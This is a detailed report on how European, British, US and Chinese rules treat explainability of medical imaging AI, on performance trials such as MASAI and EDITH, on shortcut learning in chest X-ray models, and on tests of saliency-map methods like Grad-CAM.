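The Act sets no standard of faithfulness either, so a heat map that concealed the drain-reading program's shortcut could still pass for an aid to interpretation. But a critic could cite Article 13, which requires the information in the instructions to be correct as well as clear, and the MDR, which bans misleading users by claiming properties the device doesn't have. European law may therefore penalize a false explanation more readily than a missing one.

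The AI Act requires makers to show assessors more. The maker's technical documentation must describe the system's general logic and main design choices. If a notified body has exhausted other reasonable ways of checking compliance, it can also make a reasoned request for access to the trained model, including its parameters. With that access, an outside analyst could disable the drain feature and observe the effect.

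### Human oversight, and the patient's right to an explanation

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people should be able to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what might help, so makers don't have to provide heat maps or any other particular kind of explanation.

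The pneumothorax program's hardest errors to oversee are the X-rays it fails to flag, because explanations attached to flags don't help clinicians find them. Testing whether explanations help clinicians catch mistakes at all would take experiments with radiologists, which Article 14 does not require a maker to run.

Of these provisions, only Article 86 gives a right to the person affected by a decision. That person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when the system is high-risk, the deployer based the decision on its output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

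But Article 86 covers only the systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Medical devices are normally high-risk because they are regulated products, not because they appear on this list. So a patient would usually have no claim under Article 86 if the program missed their collapsed lung. Annex III does include systems for triaging emergency patients, so software that ranks people arriving at an emergency department could be both a medical device and an Annex III system. It is unclear whether only reordering X-rays counts as patient triage.

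Even where the right applies, a hospital might satisfy it without knowing anything about the network. It could tell the patient that the software marked the X-ray routine and that a radiologist therefore read it four hours later. That would clearly explain the system's role in the decision, and a patient might find it more useful than a description of internal features. But it would not reveal that the software missed the collapse because there was no drain. Data-protection law gives patients some separate rights to information, which matter mostly in disputes about liability.

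### How the two laws fit together

*Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation*, usually cited as MDCG 2025-6, is the official guidance on combining the MDR and the AI Act. The Artificial Intelligence Board (AIB), made up of member state representatives, and the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) issued it in June 2025 as questions and answers, mainly for manufacturers. As OpenRegulatory explains, both laws apply to the same product. Manufacturers can add the AI Act's requirements to their existing quality system and technical documentation, as long as they fully meet both laws. High-risk status under the AI Act does not change a device's class under the MDR.

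Because neither law overrides the other, a good explanation cannot make up for a weak clinical evaluation. The AI Act also requires accuracy, so a manufacturer cannot use interpretability to avoid performance testing under that Act either.

According to the trade publisher GMP Publishing, the guidance clarifies "transparency and explainability of AI behavior," among other subjects. But it does not determine what "interpret" means in law, because under its disclaimer its views are not legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The guidance also predates a change in the timetable. The compliance date GMP Publishing gives for device makers, August 2, 2027, was correct in 2025 but no longer is.

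### What applies in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, to August 2, 2028. Its preamble attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Parliament had passed the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

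Articles 13 and 14 therefore do not yet bind device makers. The MDR does, and so do a few parts of the AI Act, such as its bans on certain practices. Since August 2026, the Act has also required makers of systems that talk to people to ensure that users know they are dealing with AI. That requirement does not oblige makers to explain how a medical chatbot arrived at its advice. The Omnibus did not amend Article 86, which formally applies already. That article probably has little practical effect before December 2, 2027, however, because the rules that make Annex III systems high-risk do not start until then.

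Products already on sale get a longer exemption. If a maker lawfully sells at least one unit of a type and model in the EU before August 2, 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but it is uncertain whether this deadline covers systems used in public hospitals. The exemption could discourage makers from fixing a shortcut. For example, the maker of the drain-reading program would have a reason to launch before the 2028 deadline and then leave the network unchanged, even if redesigning it were the best remedy.

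The European Union can also narrow the duties before they begin. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where device law and other product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act does. In those cases it can limit many of the Act's requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, as long as overall protection does not fall.

The outcome for explanation may depend on how the Commission reads Article 13. If the article mainly requires good instructions, the Commission could reasonably find the two laws equivalent, because the MDR already requires instructions for use and measures to reduce user error. But the MDR has no equivalent requirement if Article 13 means that clinicians must be able to tell why a system produced an output. The Commission must also publish guidelines by August 1, 2027 on how makers can combine the AI Act with product law, and these may show which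 reading it prefers.

Someone will also have to judge the explanations makers submit. The Omnibus lists codes for the kinds of AI a notified body is competent to assess. The codes separate symbolic AI from machine learning and generative AI, and machine learning on images from machine learning on text, but none refers to methods for studying a network's internals. A notified body could therefore hold the right designation for the pneumothorax program and have no one able to evaluate a mechanistic experiment.

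### The proposal to take devices out of the AI Act's main rules

During the negotiations over the Omnibus, manufacturers wanted device law to be the only route for medical AI. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) calls the result a disappointment for the industry. Industrial AI received an exemption after sustained pressure from Germany, but medical devices stayed under the high-risk rules. The Commission must write corresponding AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

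A separate bill could still do something similar for devices. On December 16, 2025, the Commission proposed simplifying the device regulations after an evaluation found that they had caused unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026, *Medical devices*, Parliament's research service). According to a Mondaq legal commentary, the proposal would put AI requirements inside device law and make that law the main regime for medical AI.

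Parliament's health committee approved the bill on December 3, 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organizations, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Manufacturers and the TÜV-Verband both have a financial interest in the outcome, since manufacturers pay for assessments and some TÜV companies sell them. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that Parliament would vote in December. The Council, which represents the national governments, must also agree before the rules change.

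If the bill passes with the AI provisions intact, what makers must explain will depend on how much of Articles 13 and 14 device law adopts. If device law copies them closely, makers' duties will stay much the same. If it leaves them out, the phrase about a device's "mode of action" will again be the nearest thing in European device law to a rule on how software reaches its output.

### Britain's experiments

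Device law in Great Britain still derives from the EU directives that came before the MDR, and it contains no general duty to explain an AI output. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has been looking for a better approach through a trial project and an advisory commission.

The trial project is the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox that MHRA opened in 2024. In it, companies and the regulator use real products to work on problems that existing rules handle poorly. The problems in the pilot included explainability, false statements in generated text, and monitoring after sale. According to a headline in Citeline's *UK MHRA’s Medtech Regulatory Update Must Keep Future EU MDR Changes*, the Airlock is moving into a second phase.

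A sandbox would be a good place to try out mechanistic evidence, because MHRA could examine it before deciding whether to ask for it generally. For example, a company could disable its program's drain feature, and MHRA could see whether it learned anything from the result that it couldn't learn from accuracy figures for patients without a drain. But taking part does not authorize a product, and what MHRA learns from a few volunteers does not bind other companies.

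In September 2025, the MHRA set up the National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on a new framework, with recommendations due in 2026. The commission asked for evidence on whether the current rules are adequate, how to keep patients safe as AI products change, and how to divide responsibility among regulators, companies, health care organizations and individuals. Explanations are useful for the last question as well as for approval, because dividing responsibility fairly depends partly on finding out what caused an error.

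### A shared definition of explainability

FDA, Health Canada and MHRA published joint guiding principles on transparency for machine-learning devices in June 2024. The principles have no legal force, but unlike the AI Act, they define explainability, as the degree to which someone can explain a device's "logic" in a way a person can understand. "Logic" here means information about how the device reached a result, or about the basis for a decision or recommendation.

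The definition combines a program's mechanism with the basis for its recommendation, which a doctor can check separately. It also covers whether people can understand an explanation, but doesn't mention faithfulness, meaning whether the explanation matches what the program does. For example, "The program looks for the edge of the lung" is easy to understand even if the program actually looks for a drain.

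The principles cover who needs information about a device and why, what information they need, and where, when and how to provide it. The audience includes patients, clinicians who use the device, and people who buy or manage it. Makers should communicate the device's intended use, performance, limitations and known biases, and its logic when available. The maker of an opaque network could therefore follow the principles without explaining any individual output.

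### China's link between explanation and testing

China's device regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, ties explainability more closely to performance testing. Its 2022 guideline on registering AI devices distinguishes white-box algorithms, whose features people can relate to medical knowledge, from black-box algorithms, which extract features automatically. The regulator asks makers to analyze what affects an algorithm's performance, such as the imaging equipment or a lesion's characteristics, and presents this analysis as a way to make the algorithm more explainable.

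By this standard, Neurocareai's separate results for Fujifilm X-rays would help explain its program, as would separate results for patients with and without drains. This approach is practical because a reviewer often needs to know what a program is sensitive to rather than how the network computes its score. But like subgroup testing, such an analysis could miss shortcuts that nobody suspected.

In December 2026, the rules compare as follows:

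| Jurisdiction and text | Is explanation required? | For whom? | Can it substitute for performance data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Medical Device Regulation | No, but the maker must describe the device's mode of action | Notified body | Only if the maker can justify using nonclinical tests alone, which is very hard for a diagnostic claim |
| EU: AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | From August 2028, users must be able to interpret outputs; no particular kind of explanation is specified | Hospitals and clinicians | No |
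| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | Yes for Annex III uses, which exclude most medical devices | The person affected | No |
| Great Britain: device law | No general requirement | No one specified | No |
| US: device law | No general requirement, but a reviewable basis can help exempt some decision-support software | Health professionals | No |
| US, Canada and UK: joint principles | Recommended when available, not binding | Clinicians, patients and others | No |
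| China: 2022 guideline | Makers should analyze what affects performance | Regulator's reviewers | No |

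## Testing outcomes: what studies of performance show and miss

Regulators in all these jurisdictions rely mainly on performance data, which vary greatly in quality. A maker can test its system on stored images, on images from other hospitals, with doctors reading test cases, alongside real care with its output hidden, or in a randomized trial. Each of these methods generally rules out more sources of error than the one before it, and costs more. Whether evidence about a model's internals can add anything depends on what the best of these studies leave unknown.

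### From stored images to randomized trials

In a retrospective test, researchers run the model on stored images with known diagnoses. If the developer kept those patients out of the training data, a good score cannot come from simple memorization. The test is cheap because the images and diagnoses already exist. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021) tested an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 women in southern Sweden who had developed breast cancer after a screening that found nothing. Two radiologists then judged whether each cancer had been visible and whether the system had located it. Such a study can show that a system might have caught missed cancers, but not how many healthy women it would have sent for more tests, because every woman in the study had cancer.

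External validation can also show that a model relies on one hospital's equipment or habits, but not that it relies on features common to all hospitals, such as chest drains. The main difficulty is obtaining images from other hospitals and labeling them to a common standard.

In a reader study, doctors interpret test cases with the software's help, and usually also without it for comparison. Such a study can show that an accurate model is useful to doctors. Specialists' time is expensive, so these studies tend to be small. Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, note that studies comparing AI with clinicians had used a median of only four experts, who lacked the patient records they would normally consult.

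A study's result can also depend on which doctors take part. Genin and Grote describe a skin cancer experiment by Tschandl and colleagues in which AI advice helped less experienced dermatologists substantially and experienced ones only marginally. Experienced dermatologists who were confident in their diagnosis but changed it to agree with the AI tended to be wrong. A study that recruited mostly junior doctors would miss this harm.

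In a silent deployment, the software runs on current patients while clinicians work without seeing its output. This can reveal practical failures that don't show up in tests on clean, archived data. For example, when Google Health introduced an algorithm for diabetic eye disease in eleven Thai clinics, it rejected more than a fifth of the images, many because of poor lighting. The clinics asked those patients to come back another day. A silent deployment could have exposed the problem first. But the hospital still has to install the software and wait for diagnoses, and its patients don't benefit in the meantime. Someone must also decide what to do if the hidden output points to a cancer that the radiologists missed.

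ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish mammography study, dealt with that last difficulty by hiding the AI's output only at first. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, but any examination scored above a preset threshold went to a consensus meeting, even if no radiologist had selected it. The researchers could therefore measure what the radiologists found on their own without withholding the AI's findings from patients.

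A randomized trial assigns patients by chance to care with or without the software, then compares their outcomes. Random assignment guards against the AI group doing better only because its patients were younger or healthier to begin with. The results also reflect how clinicians respond to the software. But a trial can take years and require many thousands of patients, whereas Neurocareai's clearance relied on a test of 839 X-rays.

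### The MASAI trial

The strongest case for judging medical AI by outcomes alone comes from Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a Swedish randomized trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

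The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due. Screening may have missed them, or they may have grown quickly, and they are often more aggressive than cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gives the final results. The counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

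| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers designed MASAI to test whether AI support was non-inferior, meaning they had to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20 percent higher than the control group's. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the control rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so the trial met its goal. It did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because chance could easily produce a difference of this size. News reports of a 12 percent reduction usually omitted this caveat, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a paper by an expert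 panel, correctly called the difference nonsignificant.

The evidence for other benefits is stronger. Radiologists found 29 percent more cancers at screening with AI, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI cut their reading workload by 44 percent. Even these results required a large trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Screening found 6.1 cancers per thousand women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance.

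It is less clear how much the additional cancers matter. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the two groups started with similar numbers of cancers, most of the additional ones would not have been found within two years under ordinary screening. Some would probably have been found later at a more dangerous stage, and others might never have caused harm. The expert panel favors the first possibility because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds could help settle the question. If AI mainly finds cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer left to find in the next round.

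MASAI did not require an explanation of how the model works. Transpara marked areas of possible cancer for radiologists, but nobody had to establish which image features led to those marks. Even if Transpara relied partly on shortcuts, the comparison between the groups would still be fair for those four sites. The trial therefore supports what Gerdes (2024), in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, calls the validation perspective, which puts confirmed performance ahead of explanation.

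However, a successful trial does not always show that the model contributed to the result. The ScreenTrustMRI trial followed women whose mammograms were negative but whom AI rated at high risk of breast cancer. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" among women who also had an MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. This comparison shows that MRI helps women whom the AI selected. To show that the AI selected the right women, researchers would also need to scan women chosen in some other way.

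### How good scores hid shortcuts

A high score lower on the ladder can be seriously misleading. The best-known demonstrations date from 2018 to 2021 and concern research models that are now obsolete, so their error rates are a poor guide to current products. The demonstrations still show how a test can fail.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. A network trained on both sets achieved an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from the same two institutions, but only 0.815 on patients from Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2 percent of NIH's. Ranking X-rays by source alone, with every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, therefore achieved an AUROC of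 0.861.

Ranking X-rays by hospital works because AUROC compares pairs of X-rays, one with the disease and one without. Mount Sinai supplied about nine in ten of the X-rays with pneumonia and NIH about eight in ten of those without, so most pairs end up in the right order. The ranking doesn't help within a single hospital, where the network trained on both scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). Its Indiana score was no worse than these, so the external test mainly showed how inflated the original 0.931 was.

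The team then tested the explanation by training the network on different sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with pneumonia in 5 percent of each set. When the disease was equally common at both institutions, the network scored 0.739 on patients from those institutions and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When 9.9 percent of Mount Sinai's patients and 0.1 percent of NIH's had pneumonia, the score rose to 0.899 at the two institutions and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is good causal evidence that networks use differences between hospitals to make predictions, and the team obtained it without identifying which parts of the network were responsible.

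Training and testing at one hospital would not remove the problem. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error in the test set. The two departments used different manufacturers' machines, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The researchers noticed the visible differences between the images only after reviewing them by hand.

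During the pandemic, researchers quickly built models to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined several of them in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their computer science school at the University of Washington reported that the models relied on medically irrelevant features such as text markers and the patient's position (Allen School, 2021). Performance fell on new datasets, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. To find the cause, the team edited images and used saliency maps, some of which pointed to text, arrows or the corners of the image. Whether such maps can reliably reveal shortcuts is a separate question.

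The way researchers assembled their data made shortcuts likely. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, an Italian study of COVID-19 detection, notes that most published papers took their X-rays of people without COVID-19 from a collection of images of children aged one to five. If the COVID-19 patients were adults, a model could score well on a test set drawn from the same sources by telling adults from children.

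In the chest drain study, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a public copy of a well-known chest X-ray model. Its overall AUROC for collapsed lungs was 0.87, which matched the published figure, but it was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. Positive results were correct 90 percent of the time for patients with a drain, compared with 60 percent for the others.

The same study tried three ways of finding such hidden groups. In the first, an expert lists the important subtypes of a disease in advance and labels the test cases, but this misses any subtype the expert did not think of. In the second, a radiologist reviews the model's errors for patterns, which is how the drains were noticed, but rare patterns are easy to overlook. In the third, a program groups the cases automatically. The researchers grouped X-rays of collapsed lungs by the network's internal representation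 of each image, then compared a group with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17 percent of the first group and 84 percent of the second, a difference that a person inspecting both groups could have noticed. However, the method did not separate the known subtypes well on X-rays of bones and joints.

Work from 2026 treats hidden failures as an unsolved problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes medical imaging systems that do well on average but fail on clinically meaningful groups, often because they rely on site-specific artefacts or traces of the care a patient has received. The information developers have about their patients may not identify these groups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of comparing results by recorded attributes, because a model may fail on images with an unrecorded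 technical property.

Automatic searches also have gaps, according to the same paper. Methods that flag unusual images catch stark outliers but can miss subtle changes in how a machine takes the images. Grouping images by a network's internal representation can fail because training tends to make the network discard variation that seems irrelevant to the label. A map of what the network represents may therefore omit the property that makes some images hard for it to classify, which limits one simple use of internal evidence.

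CXRDetectAI, a current product, has results on X-rays without visible medical devices that are strong evidence that it depends less heavily on drains than the 2019 model did. This analysis was possible only because someone had recorded which images showed devices.

### What zero failures can prove

Even when researchers know which group to examine, they may have too few cases. Suppose a program misses a fraction *p* of the cases in some group. If the cases are independent, the chance that it catches all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after a perfect result:

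*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Cases tested, with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A program that misses a quarter of such patients could still get a perfect result on ten of them. For larger groups, dividing 3 by the number of cases approximates the upper bound on the miss rate. In a hip fracture test by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, the model caught all 192 moderately displaced fractures, which puts the upper bound for that group at about 1.5 percent. The same model found only 90 percent of subtle fractures, so its perfect result on moderately displaced fractures did not predict its performance on subtle ones.

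Large trials run into this limit because most participants do not have the disease. MASAI's AI group included 53,043 women, but only 420 of them had a cancer that counted in measuring the program's sensitivity. A type that made up 2 percent of those cancers would have accounted for about eight cases. If screening had caught all eight, the upper bound on its failure rate for that type would still have been 31 percent. Finding 300 such cases at the same rate would require screening about 1.9 million women with AI.

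For a retrospective test, a company worried about untreated collapsed lungs can search hospital archives for 300 cases instead of waiting for new ones. This is much cheaper than enlarging a trial, but the company must first know what to search for. Evidence about the model's internal workings could suggest that.

### One site, one workflow, one version

Genin and Grote accept that randomization is the best way to estimate a treatment's average effect, but they doubt how well the estimate applies elsewhere. When they wrote, researchers had completed only seven randomized trials of AI-assisted care in real clinics, six of them in four Chinese hospitals. The trials in which the number of clinicians was clear had between four and eight. With so few clinicians, chance could easily put most of the senior doctors in one group. Genin and Grote recommend assigning patients to doctors first and then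 randomizing each doctor-patient pair to care with or without AI, so that each doctor serves as their own comparison.

MASAI was far larger but had some of the same limits. Its researchers acknowledged that they tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country, that the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and that they did not collect information on race or ethnicity. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, added in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the trial did not evaluate long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness.

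Workflow matters because clinicians behave differently around new software. At first they may compete with it or concentrate harder than usual, and later they may learn to ignore it or rely on it too much. In a colonoscopy trial, Wang and colleagues tried to equalize such effects by giving the control group a sham system that raised alerts for bubbles and debris. Genin and Grote object that the false alerts could distract doctors in the control group and make the real system look better than it was. They prefer longer trials, which give the novelty time to wear off.

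They also want researchers to identify the mechanism by which AI improves outcomes, meaning how the software changed diagnosis and treatment. Researchers could study this by combining statistics with observation of clinicians at work. In MASAI, part of the benefit might come from directing radiologists' attention to suspicious areas and part from giving high-risk examinations a second reader. Another hospital would need to know which mattered more before changing either, and studying the network's internals would not show this.

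Genin and Grote briefly warn that a system that keeps learning after its trial could develop a bias the trial never tested. Ordinary updates create a similar problem. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, but version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, more than a year before the trial's final results appeared.

Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran both versions on 117,709 examinations from Norway's screening program. The newer version was better on average. Of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, it gave the top score of 10 to 689, compared with 642 for the older version. But it gave some cancers lower scores than the older version had. Under MASAI's rules, switching to it would have moved 58 of these cancers from one reader to two, and 11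 from two readers to one. In 3 of those 11 cases, both radiologists had originally judged the mammogram to be at least moderately suspicious.

Among the study's 200 interval cancers, the update raised 23 to the top score and lowered 24 from it, so it made almost no difference overall. The tumors' characteristics did not obviously explain these changes. The researchers also could not say how the update would affect recalls or false alarms, because no radiologist had worked with the new scores. MASAI's result is therefore good evidence about version 2.1, but the trial did not test that version. Performance can also decline after release without any update, as patients and equipment change.

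### Broader and repeated trials

The natural reply to Genin and Grote is that these are reasons to run more trials in more places. England launched a very large one, Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH), on November 23, 2026, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported that it had begun recruiting by December 4.

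The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), sets a target of 660,000 women at about 30 screening centers. Each center will use one approved AI tool, chosen at random, and randomly assign its clinic days to three kinds of screening. On some days two people will read the mammograms as usual, on others AI will replace the second reader, and on the rest AI will sort the mammograms for one or two readers. Because every center will use all three kinds, differences between centers should not distort the comparison. A separate study will run the participating companies' systems on mammograms from the trial to see which works best with each make of machine.

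This design addresses much of the criticism about site and workflow, though slowly and at some expense. According to the University of Warwick's *Warwick Professor to lead cutting-edge trial using AI to catch breast cancer*, the government is contributing £11 million. That is about £17 per woman. The first main analysis will cover cancers found and women recalled. Counting interval cancers requires at least three years of follow-up, and recruitment runs until November 2028, so complete figures are unlikely before late 2031. By then the companies will probably have replaced the versions the trial tested.

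Repeating a trial of this size for every update would be unrealistic. A more practical approach would be to run each new version on the trial's stored mammograms, as Larsen and colleagues did with Norwegian ones, and to reserve new trials for updates that change the handling of many women. EDITH's organizers plan to let other researchers request the images, which would make such checks easier.

EDITH will also report results by age, ethnicity, breast density and socioeconomic status. If cancer is as common in EDITH as it was in MASAI, EDITH's two AI groups will include about 3,500 cancers, and a type that makes up 2 percent of them will appear about 70 times. If none of those 70 were missed, the upper bound on the failure rate would fall from 31 percent to about 4 percent, although the cases would be spread across different AI tools and two ways of using them. Enrolling more women will not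 show how well AI performs in a group that nobody has thought to record.

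## Checking heat maps and other after-the-fact explanations in radiology

A saliency map could in principle reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to record. If a program recognized collapsed lungs by their chest drains, maps for the X-rays it flagged should highlight the drains, and a reviewer could notice the pattern without having suspected it. DeGrave and colleagues used maps this way to trace COVID-19 predictions to text and arrows on X-rays. But a map can mislead even when the program works well. Researchers have tested the common mapping methods in several ways since 2018, and most methods fail at least some of the tests.

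### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Grad-CAM is a popular method for convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through successive layers of filters. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responded in each part of the image. The rest of the network turns these maps into a score for each possible answer, such as "collapsed lung".

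Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the gradient of that score, meaning how much the score would rise if the number in one cell of a feature map rose slightly. They average the gradients over all the cells of a feature map to get a single weight for it. Then they multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results cell by cell, and replace any negative total with zero. For a score *y* and feature maps *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, each with *Z* cells, the weights *α* and the heat map *L* are:

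*α*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

*L*(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*))

Suppose a network has two feature maps of four cells each. The gradients for map 1 are 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5, so its weight is their average, 0.5. Those for map 2 are −0.4, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.4, so its weight is −0.3.

| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.3 × map 2 | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
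| Top right | 0 | 1 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −0.6 | 0 |

The Grad-CAM heat map is bright in the top left and almost dark elsewhere, although the network responded to something in every cell. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative totals to show only what supports the chosen answer. A reviewer looking into a missed collapsed lung would want to see what lowered the score, which Grad-CAM leaves out.

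Averaging also loses information. If a feature map raises the score in one corner and lowers it equally in another, its gradients average to zero, so it disappears from the heat map even though the score depends on it.

The heat map's grid is also coarse, at 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mainly used. On a chest X-ray 35 centimeters wide, each cell would cover a square 2.5 centimeters across. A drain and the edge of a collapsed lung can lie closer together than that, so one bright patch could cover both.

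Other methods give finer maps. The simplest method colors each pixel by its gradient. SmoothGrad averages these maps over noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients averages gradients as the image fades in from a blank one. Guided Backprop discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by the Grad-CAM map. XRAI builds on Integrated Gradients but adds whole regions of the image to its map, one at a time.

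### Randomizing the model

If a map describes what a network has learned, erasing what it learned should change the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on networks that classify everyday images. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared each new map with the original. In another test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95 percent of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

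Maps made from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same however much of the network the team randomized. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image without using the network. In the Integrated Gradients maps, the shape of a bird was still visible after the team randomized several blocks of layers, although the positive and negative values no longer matched the original ones. Someone judging by eye could easily have mistaken a randomized network's map for a real explanation.

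Chest drains have sharp edges, so a method that mostly traces edges would highlight a drain whether or not the program used it.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the weight test's result depends on the task. It trained networks to label only one object in images that contained more than one. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both passed this version of the test. In a picture with a single object, maps from very different networks may look alike because there is little else to highlight.

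Results from radiology support the objection. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, applied the weight test to eight methods on two public sets of chest X-rays. A method passed if its map from a fully random network resembled the original map less than the maps of two randomly chosen patients resembled each other. Five methods failed for collapsed lungs and two for pneumonia. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, which had failed in 2018, passed on both sets, while plain gradients failed for collapsed lungs. A company therefore cannot rely on a method's published record and has to run the test on its own program and its own kind of image.

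Passing the test is also only a minimum requirement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran it on a newer kind of image network, designed to show how much each patch of a picture contributes. The maps changed greatly when the weights did, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test doesn't justify that conclusion, because a map can depend on a network's weights and still misrepresent how they produce the output.

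### Finding the lesion, and finding it again

Companies often present heat maps as showing where the disease is. Arun and colleagues tested this by comparing heat maps with existing outlines of collapsed lungs. Their score approaches 1 when a map ranks every pixel inside the outline above every pixel outside it. For comparison, they averaged the outlines of earlier patients into a single shape and used it for every X-ray, regardless of what the image showed.

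This fixed shape scored 0.142. Only XRAI did significantly better, at 0.224. Grad-CAM, Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the fixed shape, and the other four methods were significantly worse, the lowest scoring 0.024. A network trained specifically to outline collapsed lungs scored 0.404. For pneumonia, where the correct areas were marked with boxes instead of outlines, the fixed shape scored 0.465, XRAI 0.519 and a purpose-built detector 0.596.

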